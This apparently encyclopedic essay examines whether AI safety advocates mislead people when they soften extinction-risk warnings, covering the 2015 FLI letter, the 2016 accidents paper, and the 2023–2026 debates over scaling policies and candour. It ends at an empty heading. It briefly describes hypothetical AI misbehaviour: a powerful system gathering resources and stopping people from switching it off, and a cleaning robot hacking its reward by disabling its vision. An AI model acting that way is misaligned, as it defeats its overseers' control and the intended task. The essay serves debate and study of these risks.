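# Is it dishonest to soften warnings about AI extinction risk?

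## What was softened, and how the dispute began

Some researchers and writers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. When talking to machine learning researchers, lawmakers or the public, some of them have opened with milder warnings that AI systems are unreliable, biased, or useful to people who make deepfakes or biological weapons. Since about 2022, people in the AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers, charities and writers who try to prevent AI catastrophes, have argued over whether this is honest.

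"Extinction risk" means the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk", a common term in the same literature, also covers outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its future, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow.

### The claim and its bad name

The argument for extinction risk starts from an ordinary engineering problem. Developers train a system to score well on an objective, a formal measure of success, and training pushes the system towards whatever raises the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the objective gives the vase no value. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but cannot list everything the robot should leave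 alone.

Now suppose the system is far more capable than any person or institution, and acts in the world at large. Its objective still covers only part of what people care about. Having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so the system would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Humans could die because they were in the way, or as a side effect. Researchers use "alignment" to mean the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and those who worry most think nobody knows how to solve it for systems that powerful. Sceptics doubt that such systems are coming soon, that they would have goals of this kind, or that developers would miss the warning signs. The dispute over honesty is about what people who accept the argument should tell people who have not heard it, and it does not depend on whether the argument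 is right.

In the mid-2010s, most machine learning researchers found the claim that AI could cause human extinction faintly embarrassing. One reason was the field's history of "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after inflated promises failed. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders of the AI developer Anthropic, a speaker who had come from physics recalled that AI researchers were so scarred by the AI winter that ambitious ideas seemed forbidden. Another remembered that there were things people could not say in 2014. Fearing very powerful AI requires believing that it is possible, so the taboo on ambitious ideas also applied to warnings about the danger.

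These are the memories of people who went against the consensus and benefited from it, and they may have become starker with time. But evidence from the period supports them. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, a podcast conversation about AI safety, reported that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI kept insisting on short-term issues only. She also cited Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, who had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*, felt the need to explain that technical arguments about managing powerful AI were "not Luddism, but common sense".

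### Two ways of putting it

A researcher who accepts the argument, and who has five minutes with a colleague or a legislator's aide, might say:

> "I think companies may build AI systems far more capable than people, and that those systems could kill everyone."

Or the researcher might say:

> "Machine learning systems often fail in conditions that their training did not cover, and we should fix that before they run hospitals and power grids."

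Saying the sentence about everyone dying is candid messaging if extinction is the speaker's chief worry and they state it as strongly as they believe it. The sentence about hospitals and power grids is about robustness, a system's ability to keep working correctly on unusual or hostile inputs, which is an established topic in machine learning and rarely alarms people. Using that sentence is softened messaging when the speaker is chiefly worried about extinction but leads with robustness because listeners will probably take it better. A common form of softened messaging is near-term framing, which presents AI risk through harms that exist now or that people expect soon, such as bias, fraud or deepfakes.

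A speaker could say the hospital sentence with complete sincerity, and it is true on any view of extinction. Whether it is softened depends on what worries the speaker most and why they chose those words, and a reader can't tell either from the sentence itself. The two documents that best illustrate the milder style are hard to judge for the same reason.

### The 2015 letter

In the first days of January 2015, the newly formed Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, gathered about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and academics in Puerto Rico. It kept journalists out and barred participants from repeating one another's statements without permission. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), these rules were meant to allow candid discussion. The meeting's public product was an open letter, which FLI had released by 11 January.

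The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) does not mention extinction, existential risk or machines more intelligent than people. Its signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They named the end of disease and poverty as possible benefits. They referred to the dangers only as "pitfalls", though they attached a longer document of research priorities. Brustein (2023), looking back in the Bloomberg Businessweek article *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, called the tone of the Puerto Rico documents "predominantly upbeat".

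The wording had wide appeal. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had set out the case for extinction risk the year before, signed it, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about smarter-than-human AI for years. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* reports that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed by the end. The institute organised the conference and was assessing its own success, but the list of signatories confirms that support was broad.

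The record does not strongly support the claim that FLI hid its real concern behind the word "pitfalls". CIO's news report on the letter, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, described FLI as an organisation that works to mitigate existential risks to humanity. The same year, FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, publicly asked in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) when, if ever, machines would outcompete humans at all intellectual tasks. Some journalists still read the letter as alarming, and Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) scolded them for it, arguing that the text was "not ominous at all".

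There are also more ordinary explanations for the mild wording. FLI had said that the meeting's purpose was to find promising research directions, so a letter recommending research was an expected result. A text that both Yudkowsky and LeCun would sign also had to be limited to claims they both accepted. It is plausible that the drafters also thought a blunter letter would fail, but the wording alone cannot show that they did.

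### The 2016 paper

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016, with authors from Google Brain (Google's deep learning research group), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its subject is accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design of real-world AI systems. They divided the subject into five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

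- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot cannot ask a human about every stray object, and has to work out from little guidance that a candy wrapper is rubbish and a cellphone is not.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
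- Distributional shift: it takes habits that it learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided presenting these problems in apocalyptic terms. In their introduction, they observed that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without those scenarios, and that invoking them invited imprecise speculation. Announcing the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) likewise called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

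The paper is mild, but it does include a paragraph, with references, on the "futurist community" and its worries about superintelligent AI. The conclusion describes small accidents as a very concrete threat and the risk of larger ones as "more difficult to gauge". A careful reader would learn that some people feared much worse, and that these authors had chosen to work on something else.

Dario Amodei, the lead author, explained the choice that August in the conversation that Conn introduced. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he thought that machine learning researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people were already building. His main reason was that a researcher can test a problem in a present-day system, learn which part of the worry is real and try again. He thought science owed a great deal to that loop. He described his difference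 with the people worried about long-term risk as "more tactical". He also said openly that the paper's problems, in a system more powerful than humans, would lead to some of Bostrom's scenarios.

He was pleased and a little surprised by the reception. Headlines praised Google for being practical. Etzioni told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei guessed that the vagueness of earlier warnings had put off sceptics like Etzioni, since it had given researchers nothing to work on.

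Later, in the Anthropic conversation, one of the paper's authors, apparently Chris Olah, put more weight on persuasion, describing the paper as "almost a kind of political project". Many people at the time did not take safety seriously. The speaker remembered planning to collect problems that colleagues already considered reasonable, often ones with an existing literature, and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. The speaker talked to some 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing. The speaker thought the list of problems had not aged well ("not really the right problems"), but that the paper had succeeded in building consensus.

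The two accounts are compatible. Amodei may have cared most about experiments and a co-author about winning colleagues over, and one person can hold both motives. Still, the recollection is first-hand evidence that the expected reception influenced what went into the paper. It does not establish that any of the authors was chiefly worried about extinction in 2016.

### What the speaker believed

Mild words can come from people in quite different states of mind, and critics of softened messaging sometimes run them together.

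Some speakers believed that extinction was the main danger but chose to talk about something else. The charge of dishonesty applies directly to them, whether or not it is justified, because they led their listeners to think about something other than what they believed was the main danger.

Other speakers cared about both. Amodei told Conn's listeners that he was interested in fairness and the economic effects of AI as well as accidents. A year later Kaufman (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, summarised Amodei's view that safety research should be worth doing as machine learning even if one ignored the long term. Amodei thought this would keep the work grounded and make it more likely to help later. In the same conversation he said that the danger could be serious if AI systems became highly capable before researchers had learned to specify complex goals. Someone with these views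 who talks about reward hacking in a cleaning robot is describing work that he values for its own sake. One can ask whether he gave the larger danger enough emphasis, but it is much harder to accuse him of dishonesty on that basis.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading deep learning researchers, signed the 2015 letter and began warning the public about far graver dangers in 2023. Both have said that their views really changed. Assuming that they already held their later views when they signed would mean accusing them of hiding a belief they did not yet have.

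People of all three kinds can sign the same joint document, and so can outright sceptics. The signatories can also include someone like Yudkowsky, who signed a mild warning but loudly gave a more alarming one elsewhere.

### How the quarrel opened

For some years the choice of framing was mostly a practical matter. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, drew on his conversations with academics to publish outreach advice about which ways of presenting the subject were well received. The public mood then changed quickly. On 29 March 2023 FLI published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings that spring, and at the end of May a large group of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction. These public warnings made fear of ridicule a weaker excuse for keeping quiet.

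The public dispute began in October 2023, when Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published a post accusing people in the movement of lying about their beliefs. They used "lying" more broadly than its narrow sense of saying something you believe is false so that others will believe it.

Critics of softened messaging make three objections. They say it misleads listeners about what the speaker thinks. They also say it wastes the speaker's credibility on lesser concerns, and damages that credibility further if the audience later discovers the greater one. Finally, they say it recruits the wrong people, who join because of robustness or bias and go on to work on those problems. Defenders mainly reply that speakers everywhere begin with what their audience can take in, and that a true statement about a real problem does not deceive anyone.

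Writers on both sides resumed the argument in 2025 and 2026. By then FLI's tone was very different from that of "robust and beneficial". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that more than 50,000 people had endorsed a new FLI statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

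## The case that softened messages mislead

The accusation of lying came from two people who wanted AI development to stop and kept hearing that their own allies disagreed. Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, described talking about a pause with politicians, investors, business peers and members of the AI safety community. They wanted to halt progress towards AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Too many of the people they talked to, they wrote, reasoned roughly like this:

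1. It would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that is not going to happen.
2. So I will argue for something feasible, even if it is not ideal.
3. If I voice a belief that sounds too extreme, or back a hopeless policy, people will take me less seriously on the feasible things.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, though I will not tell outright lies.

The third step is a worry about the Overton window, the range of views people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme.

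People can follow these steps without saying anything false, as Leahy and Alfour knew. They still concluded that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever the speaker intends and however it feels. "Predictably" matters because, on this view, if I can foresee what you will conclude from my partial account and I give it to you anyway, I am as responsible for your conclusion as if I had asserted it.

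The belief they had in mind, which was mainly about policy, was that in a saner world all AGI progress would already have stopped, and that without a stop there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. They said many people in the movement believed this but had never stated it publicly, and had stated other beliefs more prominently.

In a comment under Leahy and Alfour's post, Eli Tyre described the same habit in warnings about AI, drawing on conversations he had with people in AI policy jobs while helping to evaluate a grant. He thought that many people in AI governance say things they believe but leave out other important beliefs because those sound extreme enough to damage their credibility. His main example was the argument for regulating advanced AI because it could help someone build a biological weapon. He thought that most people who make this argument really do fear such weapons,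 but he was concerned about what they leave out.

### The quarrel over scaling policies

The post's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a developer's published commitment to pause AI development if tests show that a model has reached a stated capability level and the matching safeguards are not ready. Anthropic had adopted such a policy, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), researcher Paul Christiano's organisation, was promoting the idea. Leahy and Alfour complained that many safety people endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that everything should stop.

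They said this harmed them directly. When they asked for a halt, people told them that they were a minority even within AI safety, and that there was an acceptable way to carry on. ARC had called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the far end of an already extreme position. They said the companies racing to build AGI cited all of this against them.

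They accused Christiano of "the loudest silence", and added that anyone they had misjudged could easily prove it by stating the belief publicly. Christiano had more or less done so the week before, in a statement he wrote after several people asked him for one. He replied with a link to it and said he didn't think he had ever hidden his views.

In that statement, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He thought a global, lasting and enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce risk more than even very good scaling policies, but that it would be costly, and unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. If only Western countries paused, development might move to places with laxer rules. He estimated that a very good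 scaling policy, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He thought companies could defensibly continue if they had a good enough plan to detect and respond to rising risk. He was uneasy about the name "responsible scaling policy", since people could reasonably complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being "responsible".

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, had spent months helping to get scaling policies adopted. In *We're Not Ready*, published on 27 October, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on something like the current path. His reservations were about a partial pause. If a government banned large training runs while chips and algorithms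 kept improving, progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He liked scaling policies partly because people who thought the risk small or distant could support them too. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. One reader asked how much that had influenced his conclusion.

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, who had recently joined Anthropic, called pause advocacy "great" but thought it lacked a coherent policy, while responsible scaling policies offered a concrete first step. In a comment on Leahy and Alfour's post, he said he would press a magic button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, but he didn't think it was very important to get everyone to say so.

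These replies partly support the accusation. Prominent backers of scaling policies did think the right kind of global pause would be safer. Karnofsky even worried that people might mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition to outcomes he supported, which is close to what Leahy and Alfour said was happening. But the replies also show that these particular men weren't really "hiding" their views, since they published them with their reasons. The remaining complaint is that those views weren't prominent enough, since a legislator might read ARC's proposal and never see Christiano's post.

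Readers of Christiano's statement disagreed about how loudly to make its point. One wanted it publicized as widely as possible, because the public would take "responsible scaling policy" to mean that carrying on was safe. Another replied that people should be loud about the danger but not about the ideal pause, since forcing scientists to endorse the most extreme policy was a kind of purity test. This reader argued that climate scientists should say clearly that climate change is dangerous, but would only hurt their cause if they all had to endorse ending capitalism because it would solve the problem in theory. The response was that saying a measure would work is different from endorsing it, and that one statement can include both the ideal and the practical proposal. A milder suggestion followed, that supporters who thought a pause would be ideal could forgo wide publicity and say so in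 ARC's own document, in every scaling policy and in every proposal for regulation, so that everyone with influence over policy would know.

Leahy and Alfour have weaker evidence about how many people held the belief, mostly private conversations that outsiders cannot check. One commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this argument took place, disputed that the people they criticised held it at all. The commenter's rough figures put the chance of catastrophe at 35%, but at under 5% if a regulator imposed well-implemented scaling policies. Someone with those estimates is very worried but doesn't think a full stop is the only way to get the risk below 10%. A reader on the EA Forum, another discussion site, feared that the post would teach people to treat "genuine disagreement" as "secret dishonesty".

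There is better evidence for a milder version of the charge, that softened messages mislead listeners even when the speaker doesn't intend to deceive them. In a later exchange about candour, one commenter observed that many people in the movement think it obvious that they would stop AI development if they could, but have complicated views about which kind of stop would help. Outsiders hear them saying that stopping is naive. Another participant, who had just explained why he did not simply call for a stop, agreed that it was easy to err in that direction and that he had sometimes done so.

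### Lying without meaning to

Alfour answered objections of this kind in a follow-up, where he conceded that his first post had lacked nuance and explained what he meant by a lie. He defines lying as communicating "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This covers false statements, omissions, misdirection and ambiguity. The part about the speaker's beliefs matters most for softened messages, because a warning about unreliable software in hospitals can be accurate about hospitals and still mislead listeners about what the speaker fears.

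A person can lie under this definition by accident, much as one can accidentally insult a foreigner, or by not thinking. Alfour had worked with someone who missed five self-imposed deadlines in a row and each time assured him that the next would hold. He called the last assurance a lie because a moment's thought would have shown that it was unreliable, though he admitted that this use was non-standard and that most people would say "bullshit". By "liar" he meant someone who, at least for now, has a pattern of leaving listeners worse informed on some subject, and he did not mean that the person had a bad character.

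His most unusual claim is that people can be honest to the best of their ability and still lie consistently because of the group they belong to. In his account, a newcomer raises concerns, most of which are misunderstandings. A few are reasonable, but acting on those would require the group to change, and it is easier to find a reply that sounds good enough. Over the years the group collects these replies and remembers the ones that work best. The next honest newcomer hears a polished answer to every doubt, is persuaded, and repeats the answers to outsiders in good faith.

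This is a believable account of how softened messages could spread through an organisation whose staff all consider themselves candid, but it is hard to test. If a policy researcher gives a good reason for leading with bioterrorism, Alfour can treat the quality of the reason as a sign of the group's long practice. He granted that the process operates in every group, which must include his own.

He also allowed that some lies are justified. One may lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Bluffing in a game is harmless, and people may lie to protect their private lives from those with no right to pry. He compared lying to punching, which is bad in general but acceptable in self-defence or in a boxing club. But he thought public statements about extinction should meet extremely high standards of honesty, because people cannot easily coordinate a response to a danger while those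 who know most about it keep their opinions to themselves.

### The word "lie"

The definition annoyed people who otherwise had some sympathy. On the EA Forum, a reader named Daniel accused Leahy and Alfour of redefining "lie" in a loaded way, so that their opponents had to defend something everybody already condemns. He wrote that hiding one's beliefs in this way was misleading and arguably dishonest, but that most people would not call it a lie, or would say "lie by omission" to mark the difference. He thought the post would have been much better with "mislead" instead of "lie". He also denied that it is dishonest to campaign for a second-best policy, such as a lower minimum wage than one really wants. When another reader called his objection pedantic, Daniel answered that such rhetoric makes it harder for people to find the truth together.

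Daniel is right about ordinary usage. He is describing misleading by omission, which means causing a false belief by leaving out something the listener would expect to be told. But changing the word barely weakens the critics' argument. A minister who wrongly believes that safety researchers are content with scaling policies is just as wrong whichever word we use for how it happened.

The change does weaken the claim about motive. Leahy and Alfour also said that people were "lying for personal gain", since speakers kept quiet to win influence and stay on good terms with AI companies. A commenter pointed out that by this logic any useful step towards an unselfish goal is for personal gain. Alfour replied that some means, such as making money, benefit the person who uses them whatever their final goal, while others, such as raising standards of debate, benefit everyone. The commenter answered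 that benefiting from an act does not show that someone did it for the benefit. That seems correct, because a definition that ignores intentions cannot provide evidence about them. Another participant defended a more modest version of the argument, that people should demand unusually strong reasons before doing something normally wrong that also happens to help them.

One of Christiano's colleagues at ARC thought the accusation broke an important rule of debate. They argued that you need strong evidence before you accuse anyone of bad faith, because once you assume someone's words are calculated, you can no longer take their arguments at face value. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreed with Leahy and Alfour that concealing beliefs makes honesty harder for everyone else, but found the talk of lying and cowardice "off". She wrote that she used to deliver a very similar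 rant herself and had become more sympathetic to people who work with government since moving to Washington.

### The four reasons of 2025

Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, makes a case that depends much less on the word. In an online supplement to the book, Soares and Yudkowsky, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* (2025), consider the advice to talk about job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. They call it too clever by half and give four reasons against it:

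- It isn't honest, and people are good at noticing. An argument about something you consider secondary will seem slightly "off" to listeners, for the same reasons that made you consider it secondary. They will conclude that you are confused or holding something back, and will not want you as an ally either way.
- It is probably unnecessary. In the authors' experience, direct talk about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, goes down much better than talk about deepfakes.
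- It leads to the wrong remedies. Measures against deepfakes, or even against AI-assisted bioterrorism, differ greatly from measures that would stop companies from building superintelligence. There is some overlap, but the authors think the world is very unlikely to stumble into an adequate response to a problem it is not looking at.
- Time may be too short to lead people gradually from familiar worries to this one.

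They add that job losses and bioterrorism are real problems in their own right. But they had watched friends in policy circles bring up ChatGPT-enabled bioterrorism for years, and as far as they could tell, this had achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence.

The remedies argument is the most robust of the four because it doesn't depend on how listeners react. Suppose a softened warning succeeds completely, and a government requires companies to screen their models for help with pathogens. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right about superintelligence, the companies can comply and still build one that kills everyone. An advocate who fears pathogens most would have achieved their goal, but one who chose that topic because it was easier to raise would have directed a legislator's attention to a smaller problem.

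The claim that listeners can tell when a warning has been softened has weaker support. It is probably true of some listeners, and a mismatch between what a speaker fears and what the speaker proposes can look odd, as Soares says of a California bill that mostly asked AI companies for annual safety reports. But people who noticed nothing strange would not have told anyone, so critics will tend to remember the cases where softening failed. Soares and Yudkowsky also say they are not experts in effective politics.

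### Naming the core of the situation

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urged people in the field to say what they actually believe. In the discussion that followed, he suggested that speakers ask themselves whether they have conveyed "the real core of the situation and its direness" as they see it. He meant that they should name the main issue plainly, not that they should cause as much alarm as they can. In his view, people who expect to survive because they think humanity will change course should still say that the present course leads to disaster.

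He gave examples of sentences that pass:

- "The race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky", with the addition that humanity shouldn't be running it.
- "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death."

And of sentences that fail:

- "We can all agree" that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons.
- "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk."

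According to Soares, the bioweapons sentence fails when the speaker thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing, and the one about unlikely cases fails when the speaker believes the danger is substantial. The bioweapons sentence would be candid if it came from a biosecurity specialist whose chief worry really is bioweapons. Someone with a moderate belief therefore passes the test by stating that belief. A commenter who disagreed with Soares on many points had already said something similar about the post's advice to present one's concerns as sensible rather than shameful. The commenter argued that people who don't think everyone will die can still say, without embarrassment, that there is a real route to catastrophe and that society is doing too little about it.

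Plain speech does not have to be rude. Soares's model speaker tells a senator who is free to disagree what the speaker believes, offers to go through the reasons whenever the senator likes, and proposes working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. When Soares criticized cowardice, he was referring to what people say rather than how politely they say it, and he acknowledged that arrogance puts people off. When another commenter warned against treating contentious claims as obvious, Soares agreed that speakers should keep in mind what their listeners already believe, and said that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't.

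The test is harder to pass for people with complicated views. The participant who admitted he had erred put the danger nearer 25% than 90%, and could imagine many ways a movement to stop AI would make things worse. He therefore felt he could not honestly just say "this is ridiculous and should stop". He needs a paragraph to state his view candidly, and may not have time for one.

### Wrong, or only unwise

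Leahy and Alfour claim that hiding beliefs is both morally wrong and a terrible strategy. Either claim could be true without the other. Good evidence that softened warnings work would be enough to justify them if the only objection were strategic, but it would not answer the moral objection.

They raise the hardest case themselves, and say you should be honest even if, as far as you can tell, honesty increases the chance of doom. But most of their reasons are about consequences: lies have more side effects than the liar expects, junior people copy their leaders, and honest speakers now find more allies than they used to. These give reason to doubt that the hard case ever comes up, but do little to explain why honesty would still be right if it did.

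Alfour later put more weight on the moral claim. By 2026 he was associated with ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), he urged policy organisations to make sure their staff mention extinction when they meet politicians. When challenged on whether his approach worked better, he replied that he was writing mainly for people who value honesty for its own sake. He said many of them consider it dishonest to work at an AI policy organisation and believe in extinction risk without making that belief abundantly clear.

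Alfour's opponents could point to ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes, which it ran before it concentrated on superintelligence. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called that campaign misleading. He said that it exaggerated the harm with cherry-picked statistics, and he suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it misled anyone and asked which passages overstated the problem. By his own definition, the campaign was misleading if it left readers more wrong about deepfakes or about what ControlAI feared most, whatever the organisers' motives.

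Soares's argument is almost entirely strategic. He reports that people dismiss him as a truth-loving idealist who will not face a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. He answers that the trade-off mostly does not exist here, because blunt warnings work where careful ones fail. That makes his position easier to test and refute than Alfour's.

The purely moral position has its own difficulty, because Alfour lists some lies as justified. If one may deceive a murderer to save a friend, a speaker who sincerely thinks that milder words improve everyone's chance of survival will ask why softening a warning isn't justified too. Alfour replies that it is much easier to feel smarter than a rule such as "Don't misrepresent your beliefs" than to do better than the rule. That is a good reason for speakers to distrust the exceptions they grant themselves, particularly when silence also makes their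 careers easier, but it does not show that there are no exceptions.

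## The case that softened messages suit their audience

Defenders of softened messaging usually deny that they are misrepresenting their beliefs, and rarely argue that doing so would be justified in this case. They have at least five arguments for that denial, and someone can accept one of them while thinking the others are excuses.

### Premises before the conclusion

During his master's and PhD, Marius Hobbhahn talked to roughly 100 to 200 academics, mostly PhD students, about AI safety. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) advised, "Don't start with X-risk [existential risk] or alignment". He recommended starting with a technical problem, such as uncontrollability or the difficulty of seeing how a trained model reaches its decisions, and working from there.

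He had found that listeners took him less seriously when he opened with existential risk. Some suspected he wanted attention, and others suspected a "Pascal's mugging", an attempt to get them to put in effort by citing a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

Hobbhahn also had a reason that has less to do with popularity. When people tell him that nuclear power plants or the overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation, he is sceptical, mostly because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. A researcher who has never heard how AI could kill everyone is in the same position. If the researcher hears the conclusion before the argument, they can only judge the person making the claim.

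Hobbhahn wrote down what he usually says in *Marius' alignment pitch*, so it is possible to see whether extinction comes late or not at all. The pitch has five claims:

1. Scaling tends to work. Bigger models with more data and computing power keep getting better, and human ability is no natural ceiling, since machines have already passed it in chess, Go and many Atari games.
2. Powerful deep learning systems could become uncontrollable. A system that maximises a goal has an incentive to preserve that goal and to remove people's control over it. Hobbhahn usually just says that there are technical arguments for this, and for systems becoming deceptive, and offers to go into detail.
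3. Researchers mostly don't understand what happens inside neural networks, and choosing a sensible-sounding reward is not enough to make a system learn what they want. His example is a boat-racing game in which the system learned something its designers had not intended.
4. People should be very careful with any sufficiently powerful tool. He mentions guns, viruses and nuclear weapons, and points out that we require a licence even to drive a car.
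5. Current incentives are dangerous. Academics need publications, companies and countries want to be first to build AGI, and one careless developer is enough to give everyone a problem.

Listeners then tend to ask what anyone can do. Hobbhahn goes through the existing research approaches and says he doesn't think any one of them could solve all the problems, even if it fully succeeded. He finishes by suggesting work close to the listener's own field.

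Extinction comes up only in Hobbhahn's opening advice to speakers, not in any of the five claims. He warns there that leading with existential risk often sounds alarmist. He also asks speakers to be honest about their uncertainties, to admit when they don't know something, and to stress that researchers disagree widely about how much existential risk AI poses. He tells them to explain the arguments without forcing their beliefs on anyone. He says they can also argue that a 10% chance of AI "going really bad" is enough reason to work on safety full-time.

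The written pitch leaves out extinction but includes most of the argument that AI could cause it. Someone who accepts that AI will become far more capable, that it may resist control, and that no known method would fully prevent this is already close to that conclusion. A listener who heard only about unreliable hospital software could think about it for a week without reaching the same conclusion.

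When a reader called Nisan pointed out that the poster already mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, Hobbhahn replied that many conversations reached existential risk after covering the other material. He told another reader that this took about 30 minutes. He also thought it much more persuasive to say that there are plausible arguments for extinction, and that experts are highly uncertain about them, than to say "We're all gonna die". A speaker who is that uncertain is being honest when they give the moderate version.

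Critics can point to Hobbhahn's remark in the original post that he found it easier "not to talk about X-risk unless people actively asked me to". A visitor who left the poster after five minutes might never have heard about the risk. A commenter, harfe, pointed out that this could prolong a misunderstanding Hobbhahn himself had complained about, that AI safety means fairness, self-driving cars or medical software.

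Listeners don't learn much from "going really bad" either. Dario Amodei used a very similar phrase when he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, objected that nobody outside the field would have any idea what this meant.

Explaining premises first is therefore a good defence for a speaker who starts with loss of control and intends to go on to extinction risk. It doesn't excuse someone who plans a 30-minute explanation for a ten-minute meeting, knowing that the important part comes at the end.

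The defence may also be weakest for the audience that critics care about most. In a later note on his post, Hobbhahn reported that he had since talked more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and that people seemed much more receptive. He wrote that it is "quite intuitively scary" that we are building something smarter than us without knowing how to control it. That idea takes one sentence to explain, and lawmakers apparently did not need neural networks explained to them first.

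### Asking for $15 when you want $20

In his reply to Leahy and Alfour, Daniel, the EA Forum reader who objected to the word "lie", gave the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it might pass. He thought this was not remotely dishonest unless the campaigner elsewhere misrepresented their preference for $20. Similarly, he argued, someone can believe that a perfect society would pause AI development and still promote responsible scaling policies, given the society we have.

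This seems clearly right as a general point about politics. A legislator who voted only for ideal bills would rarely vote for anything, and people understand that supporting a compromise doesn't mean calling it perfect.

But the wage example relies on most voters already knowing that some people want $20, and not concluding that a union that asks for $15 would turn down more. A minister who is new to AI may not know that anyone serious wants a halt, and may take a proposal for safety tests to mean that its backers think tests are enough. Leahy and Alfour said that people were drawing this kind of conclusion from the support for scaling policies.

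The wage analogy also assumes that the softened request is a smaller version of the full one. A $15 wage is most of a $20 wage, and the reasons for it are the same. The analogy works fairly well for a scaling policy that could actually lead to a pause, but badly for a speaker who warns about bioterrorism and is chiefly worried about superintelligence. Screening AI models for help with pathogens is a different request from a halt, and the speaker gives a different reason for it.

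Alfour would also find Daniel's condition too weak. In *On lies and liars*, his follow-up post, he warned readers about people who say different things to different listeners. He thought such people might not feel they were lying, since they were only emphasising different parts of their beliefs. He wanted important conversations to happen in public, where it is harder to tell each listener something different. An adviser who tells friends that AI development should stop, but tells a ministry only about safety tests, might satisfy Daniel by never denying that preference. Alfour would still say the adviser had given the ministry a false picture.

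Advocating a second-best policy is still defensible if the speaker's first choice is public and easy to find. Stating that first choice needn't take long. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares imagined an AI developer who says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than others would. Soares thought the action was perhaps a bit cowardly but called the statement courageous. If that developer can state both his ideal and his compromise in two or three sentences, someone who supports safety tests probably can too.

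### Reasons the listener already has

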